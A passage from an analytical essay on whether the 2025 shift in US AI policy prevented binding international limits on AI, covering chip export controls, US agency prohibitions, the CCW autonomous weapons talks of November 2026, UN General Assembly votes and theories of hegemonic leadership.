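During these talks, the Biden administration was also trying to slow China's progress in AI. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had given the reasoning three weeks earlier, saying that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

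The controls grew stricter. The chip designer Nvidia made slower versions of its products for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote its limits to cover them. In December 2024, just over two weeks after the Lima meeting, the department added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A week before Biden left office, it announced a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

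Perry World House links these policies to Biden's National Security Strategy, which described China as intending, and increasingly able, to reshape the international order. The chip controls applied that view to AI. Xi made the nuclear statement while the controls were in force, so they did not make agreement impossible. But that statement did little to weaken China's position in the competition over AI, whereas a ban on developing certain kinds of system could have weakened it a great deal. The proposal for a ban would also have come from a government that was openly trying to keep China behind.

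The January 2025 rule would presumably have stayed in place if Biden-era policy had continued, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In this respect, at least, Beijing might have found Biden's policy harder to accept than what followed.

### The limits that US agencies had to observe

The Biden administration came closest to setting red lines in rules for its own agencies. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024) set out a policy for AI in national security. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) prohibited nine uses of AI.

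Five of them concerned people's rights. Agencies could not use AI to

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar characteristics;
- detect people's emotions from personal data without a lawful and justified reason; or
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone.

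The others concerned government decisions and military operations. Agencies could not use AI to

- estimate likely civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a sufficient warning to readers; or
- remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

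Some of these rules prohibited very little. The rules on free speech and discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and an agency could comply with the rule on intelligence reports by adding a warning. The rules on immigration and nuclear weapons were much closer to red lines. The nuclear rule used the broader wording from The Hague, so the United States held itself to a stricter standard than the one it agreed to with China three weeks later. The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive.

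The framework also ordered agencies to follow the Political Declaration when they used AI for military purposes, although other governments could not hold the United States to the Declaration. Nobody outside the government could enforce the framework in court, and a committee of deputies at the National Security Council could easily amend it.

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded "associated guidance". By then, the framework had formally been in place for over 16 months under Trump and less than three under Biden. The new memorandum forbids security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but Trump also ordered a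 classified annex, so the omission does not prove that the administration abandoned the nuclear rule.

Experts disagree about how much changed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology in Biden's Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both point to the new memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, although Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce it. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Horowitz has a good case for continuity in the armed forces' general approach to responsibility, but EPIC has the better argument on explicit prohibitions, because the public text has no equivalent of the earlier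 rules on immigration, biometric data or casualty estimates.

The memorandum also makes it harder for companies to impose their own limits. It bans companies from having the ability to disable an AI system that the government relies on, and it orders agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against this or its other policies. Nguyen traces this to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

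A treaty would have made some of these changes harder. A president can withdraw from a treaty, but usually has to give notice, and other governments can object or respond in kind. Biden's officials had written a list of prohibitions they were willing to follow, but they did not try to put any of them in a treaty.

### What officials planned next

The clearest plans concerned the Political Declaration. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". Delegates from 60 countries met near Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups: one on testing and safeguards, led by the United States and Bahrain; one on training and accountability, led by Canada and Portugal; and one on oversight, led by Austria. The delegates planned to meet again in 2025.

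Stewart's bureau also wanted to start talks with China on reducing nuclear risks, according to Kimball and Giacomo's April 2024 interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. Russia had by then rejected an American proposal to discuss what would follow New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. American officials had trouble finding a partner even where they wanted formal arms control.

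In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, former officials Horowitz and Kahn write that only 35 countries endorsed the final document of a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. The United States did not endorse it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Declaration's work helping other countries use military AI responsibly, which the policy change interrupted, as "previously done", and suggest that middle powers take it over.

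But Horowitz and Kahn do not suggest that a treaty was on the way. They want measures that reduce the risks of military AI "without constraining states from using this important technology", and they worry that UN negotiations on binding rules could lose touch with what armed forces are doing. Sullivan's advice to the incoming Trump team was similarly modest, which was to keep talking to China. Former officials have a reason to emphasise what their successors abandoned, so if they had been preparing to propose binding prohibitions, they would probably have mentioned it by now. Their silence is not conclusive, because Horowitz worked on military AI and other officials may have had different plans for civilian systems.

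Trump did end American support for some non-binding work. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution that asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI. A year later, the United States joined them in voting against the follow-up resolution, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. That resolution arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva. A Harris administration would probably have supported these discussions, but they were far from a treaty.

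### Would officials have accepted a binding prohibition?

If US policy had stayed as it was in January 2025, the United States would almost certainly not have offered to negotiate binding red lines. The Biden administration had signed a binding agreement that contained no prohibitions, and the prohibitions it had adopted were not binding under international law. After Guterres called in July 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, the administration continued to oppose one. The 2025 policy change therefore could not have been decisive, as the previous section defines the term, if the alternative was an unchanged Biden policy.

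People who blame the 2025 change can reply that policy would not have stayed the same, and that officials who saw little need for a treaty in 2024 might have changed their minds as AI systems improved. Biden's own record gives this some support. In February 2023, the nuclear limit was a clause in an American text that no other government would publicly sign. By the end of 2024, it was a rule for American agencies, 63 countries had supported it in Seoul, and Xi had accepted a narrower version. Even the Trump administration, which began by rejecting global governance of AI, agreed in May 2026 to a new dialogue with China.

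However, more capable systems are also more useful to armed forces and companies, so officials who become more afraid of AI may also become less willing to give it up. Trump's June 2026 memorandum describes AI as among the most transformative technologies in the history of US national security and concludes that agencies should adopt it faster. A Harris administration would probably have been more cautious, but it would also have been tempted to keep AI for its military and commercial uses.

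The reply is most convincing for nuclear weapons. The United States already required human control over their use, so a binding promise would have changed little in US policy, and China had accepted the basic idea. A ban on dangerous behaviours by AI systems would have been a much larger change, because officials would have had to accept international rules for American companies, which they had worked to avoid in the Council of Europe. Even on nuclear weapons, Biden's officials had almost two years after first proposing the limit to suggest making it binding, but when they approached China and Russia in May 2024, they asked for a statement rather than a binding commitment.

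## Autonomous weapons talks under two administrations

Autonomous weapons are the only subject on which governments discussed a binding AI prohibition under both Biden and Trump. The forum and most of the participants stayed the same, so the talks allow a before-and-after comparison. The talks went no better before January 2025 than afterwards, because the United States opposed a treaty under both presidents. The clearest change was in how the United States voted on UN resolutions, most of which did not require a treaty.

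### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols on different kinds of weapons. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The laser protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

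A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore stay out of it, but the consensus rule also lets it stop other governments from negotiating one. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked negotiations this way since the CCW took up autonomous weapons in May 2014.

A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work and adopts its reports by consensus. The parties then meet and decide, also by consensus, on the group's mandate, which sets out what it should do next. Much of the dispute has been about the verb in the mandate, because experts told to "consider" or "formulate" something have no authority to negotiate a treaty.

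### The American position from 2021 to 2024

In December 2021, near the end of Biden's first year, an American official in Geneva rejected a "legally-binding instrument" and proposed a non-binding code of conduct (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). The CCW's Sixth Review Conference met less than two weeks later. Such conferences, held about every five years, are the main occasions for opening negotiations on a new protocol. Russia and the United States both rejected a binding agreement at this one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The American code of conduct "received little support", Human Rights Watch (2021) reported. The parties agreed only to ten more days of meetings in 2022.

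In March 2023, just after 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for a treaty, the State Department said it was "not the right time" to negotiate one. States still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, a spokesman said in Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023). This was a real difficulty, since a broad definition of an autonomous weapon could include an ordinary landmine, while China had proposed one that covered little more than indiscriminate weapons that nobody supervises or can switch off. The spokesman did not rule out a later treaty, but he said states should first clarify how existing law applied. He invited supporters of a treaty to back an American and allied proposal as an intermediate step.

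Later that year, the United States and six allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom) proposed a more detailed text, the Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems. By 2024, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined as sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The Draft Articles contain prohibitions, which the United States summarised in a 2024 submission to the UN. States must not design autonomous weapons to

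- target civilians or spread terror among them;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage; or
- carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible.

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under certain conditions. For example, soldiers would have to act in good faith and with due diligence when relying on a weapon to choose targets, considering how well it was likely to perform, what alternatives they had and how urgent the situation was.

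This was the closest the Biden administration came to drafting an international red line on weapons. But international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already forbids armies to attack civilians deliberately or cause them excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. The prohibitions would have added little to that law, as their sponsors intended. The American submission describes the Draft Articles as understandings and clarifications of existing rules that would help states decide later whether they needed new ones.

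The submission also gives reasons to doubt that they were. Air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot had been selecting and hitting targets for decades without legal controversy. More autonomy could make weapons more accurate, so a ban might leave armies using "dumb" weapons that kill more civilians. The United States also avoided the phrase "meaningful human control", which most treaty proposals rely on. It pointed out that an operator who reflexively approves every strike has control over the weapon but exercises little judgement. That is a good objection to the phrase, but it could equally support a stricter rule on how operators decide.

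The submission's most important point for the counterfactual is that the United States was "strongly opposed" to parallel initiatives that might undermine the CCW's expert group. The United States saw consensus decision-making as one of the CCW's advantages. The Biden administration therefore wanted any agreement to come from a forum in which Russia had a veto.

### What changed in Geneva after January 2025

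The United States stayed in the talks under Trump. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an American paper on autonomy and a new version of the Draft Articles.

On 4 November 2026, shortly before the Seventh Review Conference, the United States proposed that the experts spend five more years writing a non-binding instrument. They would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the working paper in which the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and would avoid creating separate legal regimes for countries that had ratified a treaty and those that had not. The United States also argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons needed new prohibitions, and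 that these weapons could reduce the risk to civilians.

Biden's officials had made most of these arguments. Their formal position in 2024 was that it was too early to negotiate a treaty. Trump's officials proposed a timetable that would have put off the question until the 2030s, which is a harder line than the 2024 position but little different from the code of conduct that the Biden administration proposed in 2021.

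Other governments moved further than Washington did. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and by September 2026 Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says that 66 of these were parties to the CCW. Support for negotiations evidently grew despite American hostility to global AI governance.

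### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show what governments were willing to support when no country could block a decision. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2026 figures in the table come from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
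|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Yes |
| 2 December 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| 1 December 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | No |
| 29 October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | No |

The United States voted yes in 2024, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the vote total for 2025. In October 2026, the United States voted no along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, while China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reports.

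The earlier resolutions did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons, so this is less of a reversal of American policy on a ban than it first appears. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the secretary-general, and the 2024 one arranged informal consultations in New York. The 2024 text did not open treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States, vigorously opposed doing so", according to Human Rights Watch. The Biden administration thus helped keep a negotiating mandate out of the resolution before voting for it.

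By October 2026, the resolution's text called on CCW parties to move to negotiations. A Harris administration that kept Biden's position would have had to vote against it, abstain or try to weaken it. Because the resolution had become more demanding, the change in the US vote from yes to no exaggerates the change in American policy on a treaty.

The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in general in 2024 and against one in 2025. This is better evidence of a change in attitude, because the 2025 resolution called for little more than informal discussions. The First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

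In 2025 the First Committee also approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. There was no equivalent vote during the Biden years. Biden's officials had accepted human control over nuclear decisions, but they might still have disliked a text on the subject written by states without nuclear weapons. The 44 abstentions suggest that a principle Biden and Xi could affirm in a sentence became contentious once the Assembly tried to elaborate on it.

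None of these votes shows that the United States could decide the outcome in the Assembly. When it changed sides on autonomous weapons, the number of votes in favour fell from 166 to 164. Some of its allies had already voted differently from it in 2024, when it voted yes and Poland, the three Baltic states and Ukraine abstained. All five are close to Russia or at war with it, and presumably had their own reasons to be careful about limiting these weapons.

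### Endorsements at the military AI summits

The summits on responsible military AI allow a similar comparison for non-binding texts. Endorsements fell from 63 at Seoul in September 2024 to about 35 of the 85 states present at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two summits' documents but not the third, while China endorsed only the first, in The Hague in 2023.

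The drop after 2024 is large, and the American withdrawal plausibly explains part of it. Governments that valued Washington's approval had less reason to sign, and armed forces that expected to fight alongside American troops may not have wanted to accept principles that the Americans had rejected. But the American absence directly accounts for only one of the 28 missing endorsements. The total doesn't show how many of the other governments followed Washington, how many objected to the new text and how many had become more worried about war. China had also withdrawn its support four months before Trump took office.

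The summits suggest that the United States could help gather signatures for a declaration, but that is much easier than getting Russia to accept a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of that year, but the conference was only deciding whether to start negotiating one.

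In September the experts had agreed on a set of "elements", which the conference later endorsed. According to 日本時事新聞, these said that armed forces should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the kinds of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They also said that people could not transfer responsibility to machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had agreed on no specific prohibitions. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support, but the final elements omitted it.

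Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A slower proposal would have provided for 15 days of meetings a year and a draft protocol in 2028. About 100 states supported binding rules in some form, according to the Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026).

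Russia obstructed the conference from the first day, when a dispute over observers' rights held up the proceedings (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they still worked on the mandate, and early in the week a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028.

Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened next. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and no independent source confirms the details of his account of the closed meetings. The successive proposals were as follows.

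| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on a "protocol", then on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then on one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
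| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The text at 2:00 no longer committed anyone to a treaty, since the "instrument" could have been non-binding. Russia still refused it, reportedly objecting to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. Both expressions were removed, and the conference adopted its decision before dawn.

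Under the final wording, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Any state can block either the instrument or the recommendation.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. That description has some merit, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the parties took three years to move from one mandate to the other. In the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision amounted to putting off the problem for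 two more years.

#### The American and Chinese roles

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, at the conference and in the expert group in September. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering in bad faith while the American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s report.

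Both accounts can be right. The United States opposed a binding protocol, and the majority made its concessions on Friday night partly to satisfy Washington. But Løvold names only Russia as objecting to the text at 2:00. The United States may have been ready to accept negotiations on an instrument of uncertain legal status, which would have fitted its preference for a non-binding one. It did not get its five-year timetable, but the experts will meet for ten days a year, as it wanted.

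According to Bot Mutiny, China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This evidence is second-hand, and willingness to have a protocol is weak evidence of what China would accept in it. Under a definition as narrow as the one China had proposed earlier, a protocol might ban only weapons that no competent army would want. Still, Washington publicly stood in the way of negotiations at this conference and Beijing did not, which counts against the view that Chinese resistance alone made a treaty on autonomous weapons impossible.

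The position of some American allies is even less clear. France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). But Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*'s report on the conference lists both, along with Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations but hoped for a weak result, or they may have changed their minds when the talks got difficult.

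### Could American support have overcome Russia's objection?

The failure in November 2026 was close to overdetermined, since taking away the American objection would have left the Russian one.

Russia might have given way if it had been alone. Governments do not always use their vetoes, because defying everybody else can be embarrassing, and the United States might have offered Moscow something in return. But Russia had already shown that it didn't much mind being isolated on this subject. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it in voting against the General Assembly's resolution, while the United States voted in favour. In Geneva it rejected a compromise that did not even promise a treaty. And with the war in Ukraine continuing, a Harris administration would probably have had less influence in Moscow than most.

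A more basic problem with blaming the 2025 policy change is that continuing Biden's policy would not have removed the American objection, because Biden's officials objected too. A negotiating mandate would have required a Harris administration to reverse Biden's position and Russia then to yield. If each had a one-in-four chance, which seems generous, the chance of a mandate was about 6%.

Even that mandate would not have produced a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The seven states' ambitious proposal set a target of late 2027 for a draft, which governments would then have had to adopt and ratify. In the CCW, the 2025 change could at most have affected whether a treaty would exist by 2028 or 2030.

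### A treaty outside the CCW

The Russian veto applies only within the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed two ways around it well before Trump returned to office. A group of willing states could negotiate on their own, as others had done to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote.

American support could have made a real difference to such a treaty. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology, so its government might take a treaty more seriously if the United States joined. American participation would also have answered the strongest objection to negotiating a treaty without Russia, which is that it would mainly bind the countries least likely to use these weapons.

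The Biden administration, however, opposed going around the CCW. It insisted on that forum in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's account of that year's resolution suggests that it succeeded. Bonnie Docherty, a senior adviser there, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. If she is right, and the Assembly had opened negotiations in December 2024, a text could have been ready by the spring of 2026. This was the most plausible path to a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons by about now, and the United States helped to block it while Biden was still president.

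The estimate is optimistic, since Docherty's experience comes from treaties that the main military powers stayed out of. The United States objected but could not veto negotiations, because the other states had the votes to open them without it. They chose a text that the United States could support instead.

The Trump administration's no vote may even have made this route slightly easier. Sponsors have less reason to weaken a resolution when they cannot win American support anyway. In October 2026, a text calling for negotiations passed the First Committee with 163 votes. It still directed those negotiations to the CCW, so the majority had not yet decided to leave that forum. After the Review Conference, Løvold argued that the majority would now have to leave. A treaty made this way would be binding and could contain red lines, but American policy under either president would have contributed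 little to it.

### How far the comparison applies to civilian AI

The talks in Geneva are weak evidence about the prospects for other limits, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves. Russia's veto was decisive in the CCW because of the forum's rules and because Russia is a major military power that uses drones every day. Russia has no similar position in the development of the most advanced civilian AI. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the leading developers without Russian consent, so Russia's opposition, the main obstacle in November 2026, might have little effect.

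The American argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons does not easily extend to AI systems more generally. Biden's officials could say that international humanitarian law already covered these weapons and that states should clarify it before adding to it. No comparable body of international law specifies what behaviour companies must keep out of their AI systems. A government could therefore consistently consider new rules unnecessary for weapons but necessary for self-replicating systems.

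On the other hand, some of the difficulties would be worse for limits on civilian AI. Inspectors can examine a missile or a drone, but a prohibited behaviour may depend on how somebody has trained or instructed a model. The limits would also affect companies whose products governments want for economic reasons. And the diplomats in Geneva failed to agree on the word "negotiate" even after twelve years of discussions and with an agreed description of the weapons. No group of governments had done the same preparatory work on a civilian red line by January 2025, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison with what happened under Trump.

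## The argument that the 2025 policy turn was decisive

The Geneva talks give little support to people who blame Trump, but they concern only weapons, and most of the case against the 2025 policy turn is about civilian AI. Its supporters rarely spell out every step. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. The United States is pivotal, meaning that binding limits on the most advanced AI would achieve little without it.
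2. Voluntary commitments tend to harden into law when a leading state backs them.
3. US policy before 2025 was moving that way.
4. The turn stopped this process and drew other governments away from it.

Even if all four are true, the process would also have had to produce a ban by the chosen date.

### The American share of AI computing power

Companies train the most advanced AI systems on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips, so a government that can regulate those clusters can influence which systems get built. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%.

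Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report the same shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using a dataset they compiled from company announcements and other public sources up to March 2025. They estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If it covers 15%, the American systems they found make up about 11% of the world total, and the 75% figure assumes that the systems they missed are distributed similarly. They think this assumption is broadly right, but warn that countries' shares may change dramatically. They also note that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent computing power from abroad.

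The American lead is smaller in AI systems than in chips. The United Nations panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 (55% of the total), Chinese institutions 35 (33%) and everyone else 13. A ban on developing some dangerous kind of system would leave out more than half of these models if the United States did not join, and a third of them if China did not.

The first premise is therefore true of limits on what AI systems can do, since effective limits needed American participation. They also needed China's, so American participation alone could not have been sufficient. Some limits on how people use AI do not depend on the United States. The European Union has banned social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour and treat them worse as a result, and it did not need American consent to do so. For a ban on AI control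 of nuclear weapons, the United States matters because of its arsenal, not its share of the world's chips.

The American government does not own most of this computing power either. Companies held about 80% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. A president who wanted to commit the United States to a ban on self-replicating systems would have needed a legal way to make those companies comply.

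### Why a leading state might matter

The idea that international cooperation needs a leader owes much to the economist Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s became so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy by keeping its market open to other countries' goods and continuing to lend in a crisis. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. Every country benefits from stability whether or not it helps pay for it, so Kindleberger thought one large country had to accept more than its share of the cost.

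This supports the second premise only in part. The 75% figure shows that the United States was able to lead, but not that it was willing, and Kindleberger's own example is of a country that could lead but would not. American companies would have had the most to lose from a ban on some kinds of advanced AI, so an American government that led the way would have been accepting the largest loss.

Robert Keohane, a political scientist, agreed in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state can make cooperation easier, but denied that cooperation depends on one. He argued that governments also value agreements because they reveal what others are doing and make further agreements easier to reach. Institutions can therefore outlast the dominance of the state that built them, although they are harder to create than to maintain. If Keohane is right, the 2025 turn came at a bad time for international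 cooperation on AI, because governments had only just begun to build institutions for it.

Oran Young's *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991) distinguishes three kinds of leadership. Structural leaders turn a state's power into bargaining leverage, for example by offering access to its market. Entrepreneurial leaders frame the issues and broker deals, and intellectual leaders supply the ideas. Only structural leadership requires a powerful state. After January 2025, others provided the entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the panel's scientists supplied a shared account of the risks. Nobody replaced the United States as a structural leader, and it is hard to see who could have.

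Duncan Snidal would dispute even that, because he argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can do what a dominant state does, as long as its members gain from cooperating even if nobody else joins. Suppose each member loses 5 units by keeping a rule and gains 2 units for every member that keeps it, including itself. Two states would each gain 4 and lose 5, so they would not cooperate. Three would each gain 6 and lose 5, so they would benefit from cooperating.

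Whether this works for AI depends on which countries join. A ban on developing advanced systems is meant to stop anyone from building dangerous ones, but a group of every country except the United States could cover only about a quarter of the world's computing power, and without China as well it could cover only a tenth. Snidal's objection is therefore weak for such bans. It is much stronger for bans on uses, because a country that forbids social scoring protects its own citizens whatever other countries do.

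Snidal also pointed out that a dominant state can force others to accept arrangements that mainly suit itself. None of these theories implies that a strong state will lead others towards limits on AI rather than away from them.

### Do voluntary commitments become law?

In rough outline, the process would begin with a declaration that gives governments common terms. Officials and scientists would then work out how to measure compliance. Once most governments were already doing what they had promised, a treaty would require little change from them and would commit the others to do the same. A leading state could speed up the process by paying for the technical work and rewarding governments that join.

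The best example of voluntary guidelines leading to a binding agreement is from nuclear safety. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that might spread radiation across borders. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force that October. Negotiators could start from the guidelines, and both superpowers wanted the convention.

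Most voluntary commitments take longer to become binding. In 1989, exporters of dangerous pesticides and chemicals began to follow a voluntary procedure for notifying importing countries. The procedure became a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998. The treaty entered into force in 2004, and the United States never ratified it. Some commitments never become binding. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments restrict exports of missile technology, has had American support since 1987 and is still voluntary. Governments sometimes choose a voluntary arrangement because they do not want a treaty, as the Biden administration did when it proposed a code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

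Parts of non-binding AI agreements have later become binding. The United States endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019, and five years later the Council of Europe used the OECD's definition of an AI system in its binding convention. A similar change has happened without the US government's support. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to do so.

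So voluntary commitments do sometimes become binding, and a leading state can help. But in these cases governments gave legal force to duties to notify, assess or publish, while a red line forbids something outright. Going from a duty to report accidents to a ban on building something is a larger step than turning a guideline into a treaty with the same content.

### The direction of US policy before 2025

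The third premise is that the United States was already on this path. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the path back to Trump's first term. That administration endorsed the OECD principles, welcomed a similar set from the G20 group of large economies, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration then joined the Bletchley Declaration, supported the General Assembly's AI resolution, and signed the Council of Europe's convention. This record helps the case that the 2025 turn was decisive, because it suggests that not every Republican president would have been hostile to international work on AI.

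The Biden administration's last large initiative was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together government bodies that test AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced at the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, that the members had already completed a joint testing exercise. The members also issued a statement on assessing risk and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

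Work of this kind could eventually have supported a ban on a behaviour such as self-replication, because nobody can enforce such a ban without a test. This is the most charitable reading of the third premise, and it is reasonable. US policy was moving towards the shared measurement a treaty would need, but not towards a treaty that forbade anything, as Biden's record on binding limits shows. If the network had continued to grow, its members might have agreed on tests by 2027 or so, but governments would still have had to decide whether to prohibit what the tests detected.

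### What the United States stopped doing

The fourth premise combines two claims. A government can refuse to take part in something or try to stop others from taking part. The distinction matters because other countries can often carry on after a refusal.

The turn began with domestic policy. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. This ended a duty under American law but broke no international commitment. Some of the cooperation with companies later resumed voluntarily. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In May 2026, the government's AI testing centre also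 signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had made with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden.

The United States made its first international refusal at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, and the United States did not sign a statement that more than 60 nations had signed (Associated Press, 2025). CSIS notes that American officials had not yet rejected global governance outright.

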